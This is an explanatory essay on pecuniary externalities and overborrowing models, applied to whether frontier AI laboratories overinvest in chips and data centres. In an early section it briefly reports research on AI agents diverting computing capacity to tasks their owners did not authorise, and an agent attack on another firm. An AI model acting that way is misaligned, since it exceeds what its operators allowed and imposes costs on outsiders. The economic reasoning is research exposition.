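# Pecuniary externalities, overinvestment and the race to build frontier AI

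## What is a pecuniary externality, and when does it do harm?

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on other people that the chooser does not take into account. A pecuniary externality works only through market prices, as when one buyer's large order raises the price that every other buyer pays. Economists long treated such effects as harmless, because sellers gain what buyers lose. In the 1980s they worked out general conditions under which these effects do harm, and in the 2000s they began using those conditions to explain how rational borrowers can together take on too much debt in a credit boom. A similar question is whether the small number of firms racing to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, are together spending too much on chips, data centres and power.

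Technological externalities, the more familiar kind, directly change what others can produce or enjoy, as factory smoke does. In *Externalities*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Helbling calls these effects "technical" and counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

An AI laboratory can cause both pecuniary and technological externalities. Suppose it orders so many chips that the market price goes up. This price rise is a pecuniary externality. A university that also wants chips can now afford fewer, but the chips work as well as before, and the extra money the university pays goes to the chipmaker. Suppose instead that the laboratory releases a software agent that breaks into the university's computers and wipes a year of research data. This break-in is a technological externality, and nobody receives what the university has lost.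 Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as a real case of AI agents imposing costs on other firms.

Lists of the harms of AI often mix pecuniary externalities with other kinds. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts higher electricity and water prices near data centres as externalities, alongside cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. A household's higher power bill is income for whoever sells the power, but a cyberattack has no such offsetting income, so the two require different arguments.

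### Why a price rise normally cancels out

Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100 chips this quarter, and the existing laboratories buy all of them at $30,000 each. A new laboratory then enters and wants 10. The price rises to $31,000, at which the existing laboratories buy only 90, leaving 10 for the new one.

| Party | What changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Receives $1,000 more for each of 100 chips | +$100,000 |
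| Existing laboratories | Pay $1,000 more for each of the 90 chips they still buy | −$90,000 |
| Existing laboratories | Go without 10 chips, worth $30,500 each to them on average, that used to cost $30,000 | −$5,000 |
| New laboratory | Pays $31,000 each for 10 chips that it values at $33,000 | +$20,000 |
| All together | | +$25,000 |

The total of $25,000 is the benefit of moving 10 chips from users who valued them at $30,500 on average to a user who values them at $33,000. The price rise only transferred money between buyers and sellers.

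The new laboratory's own gain is $5,000 smaller than the total gain, so its private interest does not exactly match the common interest. But this gap shrinks much faster than the size of the purchase. If the laboratory bought one chip instead of ten and pushed the price up by $100, the gap would be $50, a hundredth as large. A buyer that is small relative to the market therefore pays almost exactly what its purchase costs everyone else, and has no reason to buy too much.

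Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out the general version of the argument in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. When a price changes, the gains to one side of the market offset the losses to the other. People also buy and produce different amounts, but if the price change is small, this barely affects their welfare, because everyone had already chosen the best amount at the old price. The argument assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices, that supply equals demand, and that all profits go to people whose welfare counts. The first assumption is a strong one for a chip market with a few very large customers.

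### What breaks the cancellation

The table's total assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that the existing laboratories are short of cash and cannot borrow, so that each dollar they lose also forces them to drop projects that would have earned half a dollar in profit. Their $95,000 loss then does $142,500 of damage, and the total gain of $25,000 becomes a loss of $22,500. The dollar gains and losses from the price change still cancel, but those dollars were worth more to the laboratories than to whoever received them. Complete insurance markets would prevent this, because the laboratories would have bought contracts that pay out when chip prices jump, until an extra dollar in that event was worth as much to them as to the contracts' sellers. In *Pecuniary Externalities in Economies with Financial Frictions*, Dávila and Korinek (2016) use the term distributive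 externality for the effect of a price change that moves wealth between parties who value an extra dollar differently.

*Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) works through an example in which two equally large groups each produce one good and trade for the other. There are two equally likely outcomes, and each group is better at producing for a different one. Nobody can buy insurance, so each group puts extra effort into the outcome it is worse at producing for. Both groups would be better off if they shifted some of that effort to the outcome they are better at producing for. The group that is doing well would then produce more, which would make its good cheaper and help the other group when it is poor. No single producer has a reason to make this shift, because one producer's output doesn't move the price. The shift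 would raise each group's expected utility from 1.2091 to 1.2106, about as much as a quarter of one per cent more of both goods would.

In that example people take too little risk. Lee and Zeckhauser changed the production numbers and got the opposite case, in which everyone gains if both groups take less risk. So missing insurance makes private choices inefficient, but people may take either too much risk or too little. The problem disappears when everybody faces the same opportunities and the same luck, because nobody then gains from a price change at someone else's expense.

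Gains and losses also fail to cancel when borrowing limits depend on prices. Lenders often cap a loan at a fraction of the market value of the borrower's pledged assets, which economists call a collateral constraint. For example, a firm that owns 1,000 chips worth $30,000 each and can borrow up to 60 per cent of their value has a limit of $18 million. If other firms sell chips and the price drops to $25,000, the limit falls to $15 million. Buyers of the cheaper chips gain what the sellers lose, but nobody gains the $3 million of borrowing power that the firm loses. If the firm was already at its limit, it has to cut spending or sell chips itself. Dávila and Korinek call the effect of one firm's choices on other firms' borrowing limits a collateral externality, and note that, unlike the distributive kind, it generally does not sum to zero.

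Prices can also change behavior that nobody can observe. Greenwald and Stiglitz give the example of accident insurance. An insurer cannot see how careful each customer is, so it bases premiums on customers' average care. If alcohol gets cheaper, people drink more and have more accidents, and premiums rise for everyone, including people who stay sober. Each drinker ignores this effect because one customer barely changes the average. A tax on alcohol or a subsidy for fire extinguishers can therefore leave everyone better off.

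Pinter applies related reasoning to a model of AI in which firms give computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it to tasks the owners did not authorise. Wages affect how attractive useful work is to the agents. An owner who installs more capacity ignores the effect on wages and, through wages, on other firms' agents. Pinter distinguishes this price effect from a direct, technological one, in which more diversion raises the probability of a loss that hits everyone.

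### Constrained efficiency

An outcome is constrained efficient if a planner could not improve on it while facing the same market and contract limits as private parties. Economists use this stricter test because it would be easy, but not very useful, to show that an economy with missing insurance does worse than one with perfect insurance. The planner is an imagined regulator who cannot create missing insurance markets or make borrowers keep promises that lenders could not enforce. In Dávila and Korinek's version, the planner chooses how much people borrow and invest at the start, then lets them trade at market prices. The planner's only advantage is taking account of how everyone's early choices together will move later prices.

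Greenwald and Stiglitz found that markets rarely pass even this test. Their method is to introduce a small tax or subsidy, give or take money so that every household stays exactly as well off as before, and check whether the government has anything left over. If it has, the original outcome wasted something. The ordinary effects of price changes drop out of the calculation, which leaves

dR/dt = Π − B

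Here R is the government's net revenue and t is the tax. Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in the money households need to stay equally well off, both excluding changes that come from ordinary trade at current prices. These terms include the effects of pollution and of how careful insurance customers are on average. When insurance is missing, they also include the effects of future prices, because those prices determine what people's savings will buy in good times and bad. The expression is zero only in special cases. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that economies with incomplete markets or imperfect information, "for practical purposes, all economies", are in general not constrained efficient, and that some set of taxes and subsidies could make everyone better off.

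*Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1985; in print 1986) reached a similar result for economies in which people trade a limited set of financial assets. Outside exceptional cases, some tiny reshuffling of the existing assets would make everyone better off once the prices of goods had adjusted. *Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete* (Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues, 1990) explains why. People spend an extra dollar in different ways, so moving assets between them changes the relative prices of goods, and those price changes shift income between people in circumstances they could not insure against. With only one good there are no relative prices to change, and Peter Diamond had shown in 1967 that a stock market can then be constrained efficient. Geanakoplos and colleagues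 regard that as a lucky feature of the one-good case. They prove that with two or more goods, companies' investment decisions are also inefficient.

These theorems establish that some improvement exists, but not how large it is or whether people should invest more or less. A dramatic fall in prices is also not enough to show inefficiency. Dávila and Korinek construct a case with complete insurance, and with borrowing limits that do not depend on prices, in which price collapses of any size are constrained efficient.

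Some economists also doubt that the inefficiency is so general. Acemoglu and Şimşek, in *Moral Hazard and Efficiency in General Equilibrium with Anonymous Trading*, call the claim a "folk theorem" and re-examine it for firms that cannot observe their workers' effort. Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, in *Information and Economic Efficiency*, trace the disagreement to differences in assumptions. The theory is also hard to apply. The taxes that Dávila and Korinek derive generally differ from one type of borrower or lender to another, and a real regulator knows much less than the theory's planner about who would gain and who would lose.

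### Acting before a crisis or after it

The IMF's *Staff Guidance Note on Macroprudential Policy* defines macroprudential policy as the use of mainly prudential tools, such as limits on lending, to contain systemic risk. Regulators set these rules in advance to limit risk across the whole financial system rather than in a single firm. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, argues in *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* that the global financial crisis exposed the limits of a firm-by-firm approach. That approach can miss systemic risk because each loan can look safe at today's asset prices even when all the loans together make those prices vulnerable to a sharp fall.

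Policymakers can act before a crisis, for example by capping mortgages relative to house values, or after one has begun, for example through emergency lending by a central bank. The models mostly support acting before. Caballero explains in *Credit Booms*, a set of lecture notes from 2026, that if all firms borrow a little less early on, asset prices fall less in a downturn, which provides some of the insurance that the market did not offer. Caballero adds that in other cases a limit on early investment is itself inefficient. Dávila and Korinek's comparison cannot settle whether advance limits work better than a rescue, because the planner in their model acts only at the start.

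### The AI race and its possible excesses

Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models. They get much of their computing from hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres. These include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also has a leading laboratory of its own. Specialised cloud firms such as CoreWeave mainly rent out AI chips. Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, supply the hardware, and lenders, including banks, bond investors and private credit funds, finance part of the construction. Together, these companies build AI capacity, meaning the installed chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models. Each company's decisions can affect the others through the price of chips, the rent for computing time, the cost of electricity and the resale value of used equipment.

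*The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) lists overinvestment among the main risks of this competition. Whether investment is too high depends on the benchmark, which could be the industry's joint profit, the choice a constrained planner would make, or the welfare of everyone affected. Investment can easily be too high by one of these benchmarks but not by the others.

AI investment could be excessive for four reasons. First, indebted firms may have to sell equipment cheaply in a bust, which lowers asset prices and so reduces what others can borrow. The benchmark here is the constrained planner. Second, laboratories compete for market share, so one laboratory's spending takes business from its rivals. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) calls that loss a "negative pecuniary externality", but "contest externality" fits better because the loss comes from a rival's better model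 winning customers. Such spending can be too high for the industry's joint profit while still benefiting customers. Third, price changes can do harm even without debt, for example when AI investment changes wages or power prices for people who cannot insure against the change. The benchmark is again the constrained planner. Fourth, accidents may harm outsiders. This risk is a technological externality, and it needs the widest benchmark, the welfare of everyone affected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures this hazard separately from the contest, since both can push laboratories to move faster.

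## Why do credit-boom models find too much borrowing?

The idea that indebted firms harm one another by selling equipment in a bust comes from economic models of credit booms. *Inefficient Credit Booms* (Lorenzoni, 2007) shows that borrowers can take on more debt than a constrained planner would choose, even when they and their lenders agree on the best contracts they can enforce. The result doesn't depend on over-optimism or on lenders counting on a government rescue, two common explanations for such booms. Everyone in the model knows how likely a bust is, and nobody expects a rescue.

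### Lorenzoni's model, date by date

The model has entrepreneurs, who are good at using capital, and consumers, who are worse at using it but have money to lend. Entrepreneurs start with limited savings and consume only at the end. Consumers receive income at every date.

At date 0, entrepreneurs borrow from consumers and turn the loan and their own savings into capital, at a cost of one unit of goods per unit of capital. At date 1, the whole economy enters either a good state or a bad state. Capital then earns some revenue but also needs maintenance. In the bad state the revenue doesn't cover the maintenance, so entrepreneurs sell some of their capital to consumers. At date 2, each unit that entrepreneurs have kept produces A units of goods, where A is more than 1. The first unit that consumers hold produces only 1, and each further unit produces less.

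Consumers will therefore buy more capital only at a lower price. As Caballero explains, the price stays at 1 in the good state, because entrepreneurs are still building new capital at that cost, but falls below 1 in the bad state. Economists use the term "fire sale" for a forced sale of specialised assets to buyers who value them less.

Neither group can make fully binding promises, a problem known as limited commitment. An entrepreneur can refuse to pay and offer the lender a smaller amount instead. If the lender says no and liquidates the firm, a fraction 1 − θ of the current revenue disappears. So at date 1 the lender can count on at most

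θa + q − γ

per unit of capital, where a is revenue, q is the resale price and γ is the maintenance cost. Against date 2 output, lenders will advance at most θA per unit. Consumers have their own commitment problem. They cannot promise at date 0 to pay entrepreneurs at date 1 if the bad state occurs, and this rules out insurance.

Entrepreneurs would very much like that insurance, because a low asset price makes cash more valuable to them. To keep one unit of capital at date 1, an entrepreneur can borrow θA and must put down the remaining q − θA. At date 2 the entrepreneur repays the loan and is left with (1 − θ)A. Each unit of the entrepreneur's own cash therefore returns

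(1 − θ)A / (q − θA)

For example, suppose A is 1.5 and θ is 0.4. A unit of cash then returns 2.25 when the price of capital is 1 and 4.5 when the price is 0.8, so a 20% fall in the price doubles the value of cash.

If cash is worth more in the bad state than at date 0, the entrepreneur repays only in the good state under the best available contract. The entrepreneur would like to receive money in the bad state, but consumers cannot commit to paying it.

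Entrepreneurs borrow too much at date 0. Every unit of capital they build with borrowed money adds to their maintenance bill in the bad state. To pay a larger bill, they sell more capital, which lowers the price for every other seller. Each entrepreneur ignores this effect because one entrepreneur is too small to change the price. If all of them borrowed and invested slightly less, each would get a higher price when cash is most valuable to them.

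Caballero stresses that this argument depends on both commitment problems. If lenders could recover everything, entrepreneurs could borrow enough to reach the ideal outcome. If consumers could sell insurance, entrepreneurs would move cash into the bad state until it was worth no more there than at date 0, and contracts could then achieve anything that a higher asset price could.

### An example in which everyone gains from less investment

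Moore (2013), in *Pecuniary Externality through Credit Constraints*, simplifies the model further by removing uncertainty and lending, so entrepreneurs invest only their own savings. Everyone knows that the capital will need maintenance at date 1 and that entrepreneurs will have to sell part of the capital to pay for it. Moore asks what happens if each entrepreneur has to hand a small amount to consumers at date 0, and so invests less.

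The table uses numbers that satisfy Moore's assumptions. Entrepreneurs start with 3 units. Maintenance costs 0.5 per unit of capital. Each unit built at date 0 yields 1.1 at the end, and each unit kept after date 1 yields a further 3.

| | Entrepreneurs invest 3 | Entrepreneurs hand over 0.1 and invest 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance bill | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Price of capital at date 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
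| Capital sold | 2.25 | 2.10 |
| Capital kept | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Entrepreneurs' final consumption | 5.55 | 5.58 |
| Consumers' profit plus the transfer | 1.50 | 1.55 |

Both groups end up better off. Entrepreneurs build less capital but keep more of it, because they have less to pay and sell the rest at a higher price. Consumers earn less on the capital they buy, but the transfer they receive more than makes up for it.

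No entrepreneur would do this alone, because the gain exists only if everyone cuts back together. One who gave away 0.1 while the others invested 3 would still face a price of 0.67, and would end up with 5.37 instead of 5.55.

The gain also requires capital kept after date 1 to yield more than twice as much as capital yields in the first period, given these savings and maintenance costs. Otherwise, entrepreneurs' loss from building less capital exceeds their gain from keeping more of it.

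### Too little borrowing and too much borrowing

Lorenzoni finds that, in equilibrium, entrepreneurs always borrow too little compared with an ideal world of fully enforceable contracts, but can borrow too much compared with what a constrained planner would choose. If contracts were fully enforceable, consumers would lend more because capital is more productive in entrepreneurs' hands. A constrained planner cannot make contracts more enforceable, but knows that entrepreneurs will have to sell capital in a bust and may therefore want them to borrow less.

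Suppose entrepreneurs borrow 100. In the ideal world they might borrow 150, while the constrained planner might choose 95. A legal reform that made debts and insurance contracts easier to enforce could justify more borrowing than there is now. Without such a reform, borrowing slightly less would be better. So "too much borrowing" in these models does not mean the economy has more productive capital than it could ideally use.

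### A fire sale in numbers

A smaller example shows how large the gap between private and social costs can be. A group of firms owes 0.75 and has no cash. Each unit of capital is worth 1 to the firms. If they sell s units altogether, outside buyers pay a price of

q = 1 − s/4

because each further unit is worth less to those buyers. The sale raises s(1 − s/4), which has to equal 0.75. This gives s = 1 and q = 0.75.

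The equation has a second solution, s = 3 and q = 0.25, but it is unstable. If the price fell slightly below 0.25, firms would have to sell more than buyers wanted, and the price would keep falling.

Now suppose the firms owe slightly more. The costs below are for a small increase in debt, expressed per unit of extra debt.

A firm that takes the price of 0.75 as given expects to sell 1/0.75 = 1.33 units of capital to repay one more unit of debt. It gives up capital worth 1.33 to settle a debt of 1, at a net cost of 0.33.

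But when all firms owe more, their sales push the price down. Selling s units raises s − s²/4, so when s is 1, each further unit raises only 1 − s/2 = 0.5. The firms therefore have to sell 2 units, rather than 1.33, for each extra unit of debt. Each unit sold moves from a firm that values it at 1 to a buyer who values it at 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Society therefore loses 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 for each extra unit of debt.

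The wedge, the gap between the private and social cost of one more unit of debt, is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17. It comes from the sales firms make only because the price has dropped. One more unit of debt lowers the price by 0.5, so firms receive 0.5 less for the unit they were already selling. To make up the shortfall, they sell another 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 units, and each extra unit sold wastes 0.25.

Together, the firms give up 2 units of capital to settle 1 unit of debt, so their joint profit falls by 1.00. Half of that loss is a gain to the buyers, who get the capital cheaply. So if the firms could agree on how much to borrow, they would treat debt as costlier than it is for society, and might borrow less than a planner would want.

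The wedge is small when firms owe little, and grows quickly as they owe more:

| Total debt | Units sold | Price | Cost to one firm | Cost to society | Wedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 2.000 | 1.333 |

Firms can't raise more than 1 in this market, however much they sell. Close to that limit, a little more debt forces very large sales.

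These figures apply once the bust has arrived, but firms borrow when a bust is only a possibility. If a bust has a one-in-ten chance and extra debt does no harm otherwise, the expected wedge at a debt of 0.75 is 0.017. A tax of about 1.7 per cent of the amount borrowed would then make each firm face the full social cost. In Lorenzoni's model, firms sell capital to cover maintenance rather than to repay debt, but the reasoning is the same because firms that borrow more at date 0 have more capital to maintain.

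### Two externalities in one formula

Dávila and Korinek derived a general formula for the wedge. It covers firms with specialised equipment, banks that lend to such firms, homeowners with mortgages, and traders who hold risky assets. They write it as a tax on saving. With the sign reversed, it gives the right charge on one more unit of borrowing that falls due in a particular state:

charge = ΔMRS × D + κ × C

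D = −(∂q/∂N) × ΔK − (∂m/∂N) × X

C = (∂Φ/∂q) × (∂q/∂N)

N is the borrowers' combined net worth in that state, not counting their capital, and q is the price of capital. ∂q/∂N is how much the price rises when N increases by one unit.

The distributive externality is ΔMRS × D. ΔMRS measures how much more borrowers value an extra dollar in that state than lenders do, relative to how each values a dollar at date 0. ΔK is the amount of capital borrowers buy, which is negative if they sell. The last part of D is the corresponding term for the bond market, where m is the price of a bond and X is the number of bonds borrowers buy.

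The fire-sale example contains only this externality. A firm with one more dollar could keep 1.33 units of capital, while a dollar is worth 1 to the buyers. If both sides value a date 0 dollar at 1, ΔMRS is therefore 0.33. One more unit of wealth would raise the price by 0.5, and the firms sell one unit, so D is 0.5. The charge is 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.17, which equals the wedge.

The collateral externality is κ × C, where κ is how much borrowers would gain from a slightly looser borrowing limit. Φ is the room a borrower has left under that limit, and ∂Φ/∂q is how much that room grows when the asset price q rises.

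For example, suppose firms together own a million chips and can borrow up to 60 per cent of the chips' market value. If the firms had $100 million less wealth, the price of a chip would fall by $50, and their combined borrowing limit would fall by $30 million. If they forgo 20 cents of profit for each dollar they can no longer borrow, they would lose $6 million in profit, or 6 cents for every dollar of the original $100 million. A firm that borrows more counts its own repayments but ignores these 6 cents.

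Six quantities fix the sign of the charge:

| Externality | Quantity | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Difference in how much borrowers and lenders value a dollar | Positive or negative |
| Distributive | Whether borrowers are net buyers or net sellers | Positive or negative |
| Distributive | Response of prices to borrowers' wealth | Normally positive for the price of capital |
| Collateral | Value of a looser borrowing limit | Zero or positive |
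| Collateral | Response of the limit to the asset price | Zero or positive |
| Collateral | Response of the asset price to borrowers' wealth | Normally positive |

All three collateral quantities are normally zero or positive, so a collateral externality leads to too much borrowing, except in a market where the asset price falls when people become richer. Dávila and Korinek find that such markets typically have unstable equilibria, like the second solution in the fire-sale example.

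In the standard bust, borrowers sell capital and need cash more than the buyers do, so a distributive externality leads to too much borrowing, though it can lead to too little in other cases. Dávila and Korinek find that either externality can lead firms to invest too much or too little.

Dávila and Korinek place Lorenzoni's model in the distributive group. Its borrowing limit depends on the asset price, but in the case described above entrepreneurs promise no repayment in the bad state, so the limit doesn't bind there. The harm comes from the low price at which they sell.

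The distinction also means that a regulator should worry less about fire sales among sophisticated financial firms that have insured one another than about sales to outsiders who took no part in that insurance. This does not hold if lenders have also tied borrowing limits to the price of the assets.

### Feedback between borrowing and prices

Olivier Jeanne and Anton Korinek's 2010 work on credit booms focuses on the collateral externality. In their model, insiders get more out of an asset than outsiders do, and borrow from outsiders against its market value. The insiders might be entrepreneurs with special expertise, or households that prefer to own their homes. When the asset price rises, insiders can borrow more, which supports demand for the asset and raises the price again. After bad news, the process runs in reverse. A small shock can therefore cause a large boom or bust.

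Uribe and Schmitt-Grohé, in *Financial Frictions and Aggregate Instability*, write this kind of borrowing limit as

d ≤ κqk

where d is debt, q is the asset price, k is the amount of the asset that the borrower holds, and κ is here the fraction of its value that lenders accept as security.

Jeanne and Korinek assume that lenders cannot hold the asset, so borrowers can sell it only to one another. Dávila and Korinek point out that this assumption, together with lenders who are indifferent to when they consume, removes the distributive externality. The externality that remains always leads to too much borrowing, and its harm comes entirely from the falling value of collateral, without a fire sale.

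Jeremy Stein's *Monetary Policy as Financial-Stability Regulation* (2012) applies similar reasoning to banks. Banks can borrow cheaply by issuing short-term debt, because savers accept a lower return on something they regard as safe. In a bust, banks have to sell assets to repay it. Each bank ignores how its own sales would lower the price for the others. Stein shows that how long banks borrow for matters as well as how much, since a bank with long-term debt would not need to sell so soon. Dávila and Korinek count Stein's model among those in which prices enter the borrowing limit.

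### How large is the effect?

These examples don't show how much the externality matters in a real economy. Javier Bianchi estimated this in *Overborrowing and Systemic Externalities in the Business Cycle*, which first appeared as a working paper in 2009 and was in print by 2011.

Bianchi models a small country that borrows from abroad. Households receive a varying income of two kinds. Some of it consists of goods that can be traded internationally, such as grain, and the rest of things that can only be consumed at home, such as haircuts. They can borrow only through one-period loans repayable in tradable goods, at a fixed world interest rate. Lenders cap the debt at a fraction of current income:

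debt ≤ κᵀyᵀ + κᴺpyᴺ

Here yᵀ is income from tradable goods, yᴺ is income from non-tradable goods, and p is the price of non-tradable goods in terms of tradable ones. The two κ terms are the fractions of each kind of income that lenders accept.

A crisis starts when income falls in a country with a lot of debt. Households reach the borrowing limit and cut their spending on tradable goods. Non-tradable goods cannot be sold abroad, so their relative price, p, drops. This reduces the value of the income that households borrow against, which tightens the limit and forces further cuts. If half of income comes from non-tradable goods and lenders accept the same fraction of both kinds of income as collateral, a 20 per cent fall in p lowers the limit by 10 per cent. When households are well below the limit, the same fall in income does not cause this spiral.

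Bianchi's planner chooses only how much the country borrows, within the same limit, and takes account of how debt will affect p in a crisis. With the model calibrated to emerging markets, the published article gives these results:

| | Households choose their own debt | Planner chooses debt |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run probability of a crisis | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Fall in consumption in a typical crisis | 17% | 10% |
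| Fall in capital inflows | 8% | Almost none |
| Fall in the real exchange rate | 19% | 1% |

The externality makes crises nearly fourteen times as likely and increases the fall in consumption by 7 percentage points. In the working paper, it made crises seven times as likely and increased the largest fall in consumption by 10 percentage points. The effect is large in both versions, but the gap between them shows that its size depends on the details of the exercise.

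In the published version, a tax that raises the cost of borrowing by about 5 per cent on average would remove the inefficiency. The right tax rate rises with debt and the likelihood of a crisis, but a fixed tax would achieve much of the benefit.

Bianchi's model has no investment and no asset that borrowers could sell. It shows that a collateral externality can be serious without a fire sale, but it cannot show that firms build too much. Its borrowing limit depends on current income, an assumption that may suit foreign loans to an emerging economy better than loans secured on buildings or machines.

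Bianchi and Mendoza (2010), in *Overborrowing, Financial Crises and 'Macro-prudential' Taxes*, calibrated a related model to US data, this time with an asset as collateral. Average debt was only slightly higher without regulation than with it, but crises were much more frequent and severe. A tax on debt of about 1 per cent on average, combined with a subsidy on dividends of about half a per cent, corrected this.

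So a small excess of debt can add a lot of risk, and it would be hard to spot from average debt levels. Both models estimate how much damage the externality would do if real lenders' borrowing limits worked as assumed, but neither proves that they do.

### What the overborrowing result assumes

The models differ in detail, but they find too much borrowing only under a shared set of conditions. Taken together, they give the following checklist:

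1. Borrowing more at the start leaves firms with less cash in a bust. This can happen because they have debts to repay or, as in Lorenzoni's model, because the capital they bought loses money in bad times.

2. Firms in a bust cannot borrow freely against their future output. If they could, they would take out new loans and keep their capital.

3. Many borrowers run short of cash at the same time. One firm in trouble can usually sell its assets or find new credit without moving the market.

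4. Prices fall when borrowers as a group become poorer. In a fire sale this happens because the remaining buyers have less use for the assets. In Bianchi's model it happens because households cut their spending.

5. Each borrower ignores its own effect on those prices. A firm large enough to move the market would take at least some of the damage into account, namely the part that falls on itself.

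6. The price fall does harm through at least one of two channels:
   - Firms are net sellers in the bust, they could not insure against it, and an extra dollar is worth more to them than to the buyers. This is the distributive externality.
   - Firms' borrowing limits depend on market prices, and firms have reached those limits. This is the collateral externality.

7. Firms have a real choice about how much to borrow at the start. Dávila and Korinek point out that if existing limits already dictate every decision, a planner facing the same limits has nothing to improve.

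8. Someone can restrain borrowing before the bust and compensate those who lose from the change. In Moore's example consumers earn less when the price of capital rises, and it takes the transfer at date 0 to leave them better off.

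## When do the same models find too little borrowing or investment?

Whether the models find too much borrowing depends on who sells equipment in a bust, which prices determine how much firms can borrow, and when lenders look at those prices. Economists who changed one of these assumptions have found too little borrowing or investment, or the right amount. They still compare the outcome with what a constrained planner would choose.

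### When the buyers of used equipment are short of cash

In a fire sale, the sellers need cash more than the buyers do, so a low price does harm. In ordinary years the buyers often need it more, so a low price helps. Lanteri and Rampini (2023), in *Constrained-Efficient Capital Reallocation*, cite evidence that brand-new firms buy machines averaging 5.5 years old, while ten-year-old firms buy machines averaging 4 years old. Young firms tend to have little cash, and a used machine takes less cash to buy. In Lanteri and Rampini's calibrated model, a firm that borrows as much as lenders allow must still put down 0.56 for a unit of new capital but only 0.34 for a unit of old capital. Old capital costs slightly more to use once its faster depreciation is counted, so firms with plenty of cash prefer to buy new equipment and sell it as it ages.

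A lower price for used equipment then moves wealth from sellers to buyers who need it more, which is a distributive gain in welfare. But it also lowers the resale value that buyers of new equipment can borrow against, which is a collateral loss.

Suppose firms buy 100 new machines and 100 used ones each year, and the price of a used machine falls by $1:

| Effect of the lower price | Calculation | Gain or loss |
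|---|---|---|
| Buyers of used machines save $100 and value each dollar at $1.10 | 100 × 1.10 | +$110.00 |
| Sellers receive $100 less and value each dollar at $1.00 | 100 × 1.00 | −$100.00 |
| Buyers of new machines can borrow half of the resale value, so they borrow $50 less and lose 5 cents on each dollar | 50 × 0.05 | −$2.50 |
| Total | | +$7.50 |

Lanteri and Rampini prove that in their model the distributive gain exceeds the collateral loss whenever the economy is in a steady state. This is partly because the firms with the least cash buy used equipment rather than new, and partly because lenders accept only part of the equipment's resale value as security. When they calibrate the model to US firms, the distributive externality is about 2.3 times as large as the collateral externality.

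Every new machine later becomes a used one, which adds to the supply and makes used machines cheaper for firms with little cash. The firm that buys the new machine ignores this benefit, so firms buy too little new equipment and the price of used equipment is too high.

The planner would subsidise new capital by 8.6 per cent on average and tax purchases of used capital by 103.7 per cent. Each firm would get its own tax back as a fixed sum, so the tax would discourage purchases without making buyers poorer. The price of used capital would fall by about 80 per cent, to its scrap value, and consumption would end up about 5 per cent higher.

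The 8.6 per cent subsidy comes with a very large tax on used capital, and it describes the long run, after the economy has built up a larger stock of equipment. It therefore doesn't show how much subsidy a government should pay without the tax. When Lanteri and Rampini looked for the best constant subsidy without the tax, and counted the cost of getting from today's economy to the new one, they found a rate of only 0.3 per cent.

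Even the direction can change. Lanteri and Rampini give three ways to reverse it:

- If lenders accept new equipment as security much more readily than old equipment, new equipment takes less cash to buy. Firms with little cash then buy new machines, and a higher resale price helps them borrow.
- If firms are very impatient, the effect on borrowing counts for more, because firms borrow against a machine before they resell it.
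- If firms cannot save for a time when they will need cash, the sellers may be the ones who are short of it. This is what happens in Lorenzoni's bust.

Lanteri and Rampini's model has no economy-wide booms or busts, and they note that the balance between the two externalities may differ in a downturn. Their result is therefore compatible with Lorenzoni's. Which result applies depends on whether buyers or sellers are shorter of cash when used equipment changes hands. In the same second-hand market, that could be the buyers in most years and the sellers in a crash.

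### When lenders look at earnings

Many companies borrow against their earnings rather than against particular assets. Drechsel and Kim (2022), in *Macroprudential Policy with Earnings-Based Borrowing Constraints*, study firms whose lenders set a limit of the form

debt ≤ φ(y − wℓ)

Here y is the firm's sales, w is the wage, ℓ is the labour it hires, and φ is the multiple of earnings that lenders allow. The relevant price is now the wage, and a higher wage lowers the borrowing limit. For example, a firm with sales of $100 million and a wage bill of $60 million earns $40 million. If lenders allow three times earnings, it can borrow $120 million. If wages fall by 5 per cent, its earnings rise to $43 million and its limit to $129 million.

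In Drechsel and Kim's model, borrowers who take on more debt today have less wealth in the next period, so they work more. This pushes wages down, which raises every firm's earnings and loosens the borrowing limits based on those earnings. Each borrower ignores this benefit to the others, so they all borrow too little, whether lenders count this year's earnings or next year's. If the limit were based on asset prices instead, the same loss of wealth would lower the value of collateral and tighten the limit.

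The argument depends on people working more when they become poorer. If labour supply did not respond to wealth, extra debt would not change wages in this model, and the effect on borrowing limits would disappear. The conclusion also covers only the effect that works through the borrowing limit. Price changes still move wealth between borrowers and lenders, and this distributive effect can have either sign.

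Some loan contracts limit a firm's interest payments, rather than its total debt, relative to its earnings. Extra borrowing loosens this limit by lowering wages, but it also tightens the limit by leaving people with less wealth to save, which raises interest rates. Drechsel and Kim show that firms may borrow too much or too little, depending on which effect is larger.

Limits based on earnings are common. Lian and Ma, cited by Drechsel and Kim, classified 80 per cent of US firms' credit as based on earnings and 20 per cent as based on assets. In *Earnings-Based Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, Drechsel (2023) compared the two kinds of limit using shocks that make investment cheaper or more productive. Such a shock lowers the value of existing equipment, so firms that borrow against collateral should borrow less. It also raises earnings, so firms that borrow against earnings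 should borrow more. Credit rose after these shocks in both economy-wide and firm-level data.

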